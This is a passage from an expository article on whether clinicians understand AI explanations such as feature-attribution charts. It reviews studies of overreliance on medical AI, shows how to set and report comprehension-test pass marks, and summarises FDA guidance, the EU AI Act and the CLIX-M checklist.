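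The heatmap may have had little chance to change the surgeons' decisions, because each surgeon had already answered twice about the same scan and people tend to stick to what they have said. The surgeons also judged the maps by how well the highlighted areas matched their own clinical judgement, which is a poor guide to whether the model is right. They gave an average of 6.65 out of 10 to one map for a wrong prediction and 3.13 to another for a correct one. Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to the maps, which showed the areas the model had used but described no clinical feature that a surgeon could check.

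There were also very few wrong predictions. A study with separate arms needs about 384 independent answers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in accuracy when the advice is wrong, by the same calculation as for comparing two versions of a chart. If each clinician sees eight wrong predictions and the within-person correlation is 0.2, that means about 115 clinicians per arm. A study of 35 surgeons can rule out a dramatic benefit but could miss a smaller one that is still useful.

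The ten doctors in Pavia who judged predictions about Covid-19 patients showed even more overreliance, following the model when it was wrong. Bergomi and colleagues report that the doctors agreed with 86% of the model's predictions, although half of all the predictions were wrong. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. The three doctors who knew something about AI agreed less often, between 70% and 80% of the time.

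That figure is weak evidence about the effect of the explanations, because every doctor saw all three kinds before saying whether they agreed. The order of the cases may also have encouraged agreement. Each doctor saw five right predictions and then five wrong ones, because the researchers didn't want early mistakes to put people off the explanations. The cases the model got wrong also seem to have been harder, so some of the agreement probably reflected reasonable uncertainty.

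### Influence without a right answer

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, and those recommended doses with a list of the most important features. The study had all the comparison arms, but it had no correct doses to judge the prescriptions against.

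Compared with no advice, the AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. For the other drug, the shift was the same with and without the explanation. The explanation didn't make the advice more persuasive, but we can't tell from the average shift whether it made the prescriptions better or worse. An explanation that persuaded doctors to accept good doses and reject bad ones could leave the average unchanged.

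Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and several commented that the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible. These comments are limited evidence of comprehension, since a doctor who objects to the reasons must have read them and taken them to be the model's reasons.

A later experiment in a simulated intensive care unit, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), did include unsafe advice. In 105 of 228 trials, physicians changed their prescriptions after seeing the AI's advice. Physicians whose first dose was far from the average were not reliably more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital probably can't protect patients just by monitoring the physicians who prescribe the most unusual doses.

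### Studies in which explanations seemed to help

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 clinicians judged from a photograph and a list of symptoms whether a patient had strep throat. They did four cases with the Centor score, a standard checklist, and then four with an AI prediction and one of three kinds of explanation. With the checklist, they identified 10% of the patients who had strep throat, compared with 60% when they had a prediction and a feature-attribution chart.

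However, the AI was right every time, and every clinician who saw a prediction also saw an explanation. Some or all of the improvement could have come from seeing the prediction "positive" alone when the patient was positive. The checklist, by contrast, never put the chance of strep throat above 17%, so a sensible clinician might well have answered "negative" each time.

The comparison between the three explanations is more useful, and feature attributions did poorly in it. Clinicians who saw the charts agreed with this perfect AI in 63% of cases, compared with 76% for those who saw similar photographs. They correctly judged 65% of the healthy patients with the charts, 90% with the photographs and 75% with the checklist. Gomez and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their understanding but didn't test it, so it isn't clear whether the charts confused them or made them cautious.

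The *Nature Medicine* study, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, did include wrong advice. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, it had nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis of a skin condition, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A wrong diagnosis without an explanation lowered it by 14.6%. If these are percentage points, AI with explanations helps lay people overall only if it is right more than about 61% of the time. Physicians improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the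 diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did physicians little harm but didn't make them more accurate than the diagnosis alone did.

Radiologists gained more from a different kind of text, a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and co-workers (2026) compared several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Physicians who saw the model's reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. This is plausible because a radiologist can check the medical claim in each step against the scan. A bar on Joyce's chart describes QCancer, so a GP can't check it by examining Joyce.

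Clinicians can also reject bad advice without much explanation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect advice on six difficult decisions. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who received a less prescriptive kind of advice did so 42.9% of the time. Since physicians can evidently doubt a model and choose well, an explanation has to improve on what they already do by themselves.

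### Useless explanations or puzzled readers?

These results could mean that feature attributions don't improve decisions even for people who understand them, or that they would help but the clinicians in these studies never understood them. In the first case, a hospital should stop working on the attribution chart. In the second, it should train its staff or improve the chart's wording.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study gives some support to the first reading. Participants predicted the two-feature model's output better when they could see its formula, but they didn't use the model better. The second reading fits the QCancer study, in which most medical students could name the top feature but few could define the number attached to it. If practising clinicians are similar, many of those in the decision studies were looking at explanations they couldn't interpret. This is only a guess,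 because the neurosurgeons and intensive care doctors in those studies were a different group from the students and saw different explanations.

To decide between the two readings, a study has to test comprehension and score decisions in the same people.

| Study | Participants | Tested comprehension | Scored decisions on wrong advice | Prediction-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Lay people | In a separate experiment | Yes | Yes |
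| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Lay people | Yes, by predicting the model | Yes | Yes |
| Jabbour's study, from the University of Michigan | Clinicians | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Neurosurgeons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Intensive care doctors | No | No right answer | Yes |
| Gomez and colleagues | Telehealth clinicians | Ratings only | Advice always right | No |
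| Bergomi and colleagues | Hospital doctors | Ratings only | Agreement only | No |

Only one study in the table tested both understanding and decisions, and its participants were lay people. Wang and Yin's experiments on reoffending and forests, described earlier, also tested both with lay people. Among clinicians, the 27 interviews in *Translating the machine* came closest, but they covered how explanations changed trust when the system was wrong and did not score decisions. We therefore can't tell from the studies of clinicians whether an explanation was useless or misunderstood.

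The two readings may not be the only ones. The apartment experiments suggest that people can understand a model and still miss the fact that matters. The neurosurgeons' heatmaps may have contained nothing that would expose a wrong prediction.

A study that could tell these apart wouldn't be much harder to run than the existing ones. Clinicians would judge a mixture of right and wrong predictions, half of them with charts and half without. Everyone would then take a comprehension test on charts for new patients. The test has to come last, because its questions would otherwise make people study the charts more closely than usual. The clinicians who had seen only predictions need to take it too, since doctors who are good at reading charts may also be good at spotting bad advice without them. Suppose the results for wrong predictions were these:

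| Comprehension test | Correct decisions, prediction only | Correct decisions, prediction with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 55% | 70% |
| Failed | 45% | 46% |

The chart would then have helped clinicians who could read it by 15 points, and hardly helped the others. If the top row were 55% and 56% instead, understanding the chart would have made no difference. Comparing only the 70% with the 46% would exaggerate the benefit, because 10 of those 24 points were there without the chart. Clinicians who have just spent an hour with charts will also do better on the test than those who haven't, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Both groups should therefore get the same short lesson on reading a chart before the test.

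An experiment that changes comprehension would be more convincing. The randomised test of a lesson on reading charts, described earlier, would do this if it also scored decisions. Both the chart lesson and the unrelated lesson would need the same warning that the model can be wrong. Otherwise, the chart lesson might make clinicians more suspicious without making them better at reading charts. If the group taught to read charts scored much higher on definitions but accepted as many wrong predictions as the other group, the researcher could try adding a prompt beside the longest bar, such as "Is this entry correct for your patient?"

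## Deciding whether a score is good enough, and reporting it

Suppose 40 doctors answer 70% of the questions about a feature-attribution chart correctly. There is no single pass mark for deciding whether their hospital should use the chart, because the score required depends on what the doctors will do with it, how much harm a misreading could cause, and whether anything else would catch the mistake.

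### Choosing the lowest acceptable score

Suppose a model raises an alert when it estimates that a patient has a high risk of sepsis, and for one patient the longest bar on its chart is blood lactate. One hospital might want the chart only to point doctors to the relevant part of the record. A doctor there checks the lactate result herself and makes up her own mind. If she misreads the chart, she looks in the wrong place first and loses some time.

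Another hospital might want doctors to use the chart to reject bad alerts. A doctor there who misreads it could dismiss a real alert, and a patient with sepsis could go untreated for hours.

A simple calculation shows how this affects the pass mark. Let *b* be the good that a correct reading does, *h* the harm that a misreading does, and *p* the share of readings that are correct. The chart does more good than harm when

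$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If a correct reading saves the first doctor two minutes and a misreading wastes three of her minutes, the lowest acceptable score (the floor) is 3/5, or 60%. If the second hospital considers a misreading three times as bad as a correct reading is good, its floor is 75%. If it considered a misreading ten times as bad, the floor would be 91%.

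Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, and many correct readings won't change a decision. The formula is still useful because a hospital has to state its assumptions to use it.

A second check lowers the floor. If a senior doctor reviews every dismissed alert and catches half of the mistakes, the harm from a misreading falls from three times the benefit to one and a half times, and the floor drops from 75% to 60%. The senior doctor has to look at the patient or the record, because someone who relies on the same attribution chart may misread it the same way.

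The 40 doctors scored 70%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 78% that allows for similarity between each doctor's answers. The first hospital can accept the chart, because the whole interval is above 60%. The second can't, because 70% is below its floor of 75%. It would be reckless to count on the true score being as high as 78% when a mistake could leave a patient without treatment. The second hospital could revise the chart, or introduce the senior review and accept the lower floor.

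Testing more doctors would help only if the true score were above 75%. Even if it were 80%, the hospital would need about 150 doctors answering eight questions each for an 80% chance that the whole interval would be above 75%.

Both hospitals should set their minimum passing scores before anyone takes the test, because it is easy to decide that 60% is enough after seeing a score of 70%. They also need a comparison group that takes the test without the explanations, since clinicians may be able to pass without using the chart.

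### Errors that an average hides

Some misreadings are much more dangerous than others, but an average score counts them equally. Suppose a model estimates the risk that a patient with severe pneumonia will die, and treatment with a steroid lowers the estimate by 6 percentage points. A doctor who thinks the steroid's bar shows a risk factor might stop the drug. This mistake is easy to make because it sounds medically sensible, since steroids can weaken the body's defences against infection.

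Now suppose that 40 doctors answer eight questions about this chart. They get 90% right on seven of the questions, but only 10% right on the one that asks whether the steroid raises or lowers the estimate:

$$\frac{7 \times 90\% + 10\%}{8} = 80\%$$

Even with an average score of 80%, 36 of the 40 doctors misread the bar for a treatment. If they had all guessed, about 20 would have answered correctly instead of four, so most of them probably have a firm misconception.

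The researcher should therefore list the errors one by one, with the number of doctors who made each and what it could lead to. For the pneumonia chart, the list might look like this:

| Error | Doctors (of 40) | Possible result | What else might catch it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the steroid raises the estimate | 36 | Stops a useful drug | A pharmacist's review | Don't use the chart until this is fixed |
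| Thinks a bar is a share of the total risk | 10 | Gives the family a wrong account of the risk | Very little | Reword the label |
| Adds two bars together | 8 | Expects too large a fall in risk | The next estimate | Show the combined effect |
| Names the wrong top feature | 3 | Checks the wrong result first | The record itself | Accept |

It is best to fill in the first, third and fourth columns before the test, so that the results can't influence the judgement of what is dangerous. Afterwards, the researcher should ask the doctors who made a dangerous error what they thought the bar meant. If they misread the question rather than the chart, the researcher should fix the question.

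A hospital can then set a limit for each dangerous error as well as a floor for the average. A strict limit takes a surprisingly large test. If none of 40 doctors makes an error, it could still affect about 7% of all doctors. To show that it affects fewer than 5%, the hospital would need 59 doctors in a row without a single mistake, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

This means that if 5% of doctors made the error, there would be slightly less than a 5% chance of finding none among 59.

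### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance the FDA issued on 29 January 2026, explains which software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. Such software must meet four criteria, the most relevant here being that it is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

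The FDA recommends meeting this criterion with a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, and which inputs it needs. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected values. Joyce Acorn's chart would provide only a small part of this information, and nothing about how well QCancer performs for patients like her. The guidance also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant information first, with more detail available.

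The FDA comes close to asking for a comprehension test when it writes that "developers may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check whether they meet the criterion. It doesn't specify what the test should contain or what score would be enough, so a developer could rely on a usability questionnaire, which wouldn't test comprehension.

Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm can't use this route, however good its explanations are. The FDA considers it a device, partly because clinicians who must act urgently are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the alarm. Software that analyses medical images is also a device.

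The FDA's guidance on human factors covers whether people can use a device safely. On 29 May 2026 the agency issued the final version of *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, which bases what manufacturers should submit on risk. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, writes that the FDA had requested such information for years without always making clear which devices needed testing. According to the consultancy Exponent (2026), the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding this, and the FDA's submission templates were due to include a section on human factors validation from 1 August.

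These rules could indirectly lead to a comprehension test. Human factors testing concentrates on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user gets them wrong. If a doctor could dismiss a real sepsis alert after misreading its chart, reading the chart is arguably a critical task, so the manufacturer should test whether doctors can do it.

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, such tests should cover every critical task and have at least 15 users from each user group, according to Research Collective's *FDA Human Factors FAQs*. The FDA issued a new version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026. Fifteen users are enough to reveal common problems, but if one doctor in ten misreads a bar, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 15 will do so.

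### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act does not require every AI system used in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. Bergomi and colleagues write that it will do so, and similar claims are common.

The relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Medical AI is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a component that only assists users or makes a service more efficient doesn't count as a safety component.

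Article 13 in the European Commission's consolidated text requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be comprehensible to deployers and, "where applicable", must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Article 14 requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interpret its output correctly, to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and to disregard it when necessary. Correct interpretation should take into account "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". SHAP would be one such tool, but neither article requires it or any other explanation method. If the model is complex, an explanation may be the most practical way to comply, but a developer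 could also use a model simple enough for doctors to follow.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the person affected by a decision, not the clinician, a right to an explanation. A patient can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, and a list of SHAP values would be a poor answer. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

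| Article | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers make the output interpretable for hospitals | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| 14 | Developers enable overseers to interpret the output correctly | The same dates |
| 86 | Hospitals explain certain decisions to the patients affected | 2 August 2026, for Annex III systems only |

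The 2026 amendment postponed the dates for Articles 13 and 14, largely because the technical standards were late. It didn't set a new date for Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date stayed the same. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much patients can use their Article 86 right before then.

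Most systems on the market before Articles 13 and 14 apply will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. How the AI Act applies to medical devices may also change, since a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would amend both the medical device rules and the list that links them to the Act.

None of the three articles requires a comprehension test or sets a pass mark. Yet it is hard to see how a developer could show that doctors can "correctly interpret" an output without asking some of them to interpret it. A good test score would be sensible evidence, and the delayed standards could still require something similar.

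Hospitals must also support their staff's AI literacy, but because of the amendment they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. A lesson on reading charts would presumably count as support, even if nobody checked whether it worked.

### What the CLIX-M checklist covers

Researchers have started to write their own standards. The most detailed one for clinical explanations is the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025). Its 14 items draw on a qualitative study and earlier research, and it is meant for people who develop, evaluate or review explanations in clinical decision support.

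Evaluators first state what the explanation is for. Clinicians then rate it on three four-point scales: how relevant it is to the task, how well it fits medical knowledge, and whether they could act on it. Five items concern the explanation's technical quality, such as whether it matches the known answer, when there is one, and whether different methods agree on the direction of a feature's contribution. The last five cover the patient's course over time, bias, the model's errors, interpretation of the findings, and the explanation's limits.

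Brankovic and colleagues say that the threshold for an acceptable rating depends on the intended use, and they advise against combining the three clinical ratings into one score, except to give an overall impression of usability. Both pieces of advice also suit comprehension tests.

None of the 14 items involves testing whether clinicians understand the explanation. A useful explanation, such as a heatmap that shows a model's reliance on chest drains, can also get a low rating for medical fit.

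The checklist also advises showing clinicians only highly relevant features that they can act on. Brankovic and colleagues give length of stay as an example of a feature that predicts deterioration but that doctors can't act on, and suggest leaving it out or offering it as optional context. Leaving it out makes the screen tidier, but if length of stay has the largest effect on a patient's estimate, every doctor who relies on the chart will get the removal question wrong.

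Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to revise it with a wider group of experts, so they could still add a comprehension item. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) also don't ask developers to check whether the intended readers understand the explanations in their newer framework, *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*. They ask developers to check that explanations are clinically coherent and that the top features stay the same when the analysis is repeated, for example on 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

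### What a report has to state

"Clinicians understood the explanation well (70% correct)" could mean that 28 of 40 doctors found the longest bar, or that 40 doctors answered most of a difficult set of questions about how the model behaves. To judge such a score, a reader needs to know:

- what clinicians will use the explanation for, the lowest acceptable score, and whether the researchers chose it before the test;
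- the exact questions and answer options, the baseline values, and whether the answer key came from the model or from the explanation;
- who took the test, what training they had, how many dropped out, and whether the researchers excluded anyone for failing a comprehension check;
- the score with an interval that allows for repeated answers from the same person, and the score expected from guessing;
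- how clinicians did on the same questions without the explanation;
- how many clinicians made each dangerous error, including the errors that nobody made;
- which versions of the model and the chart the researchers tested.
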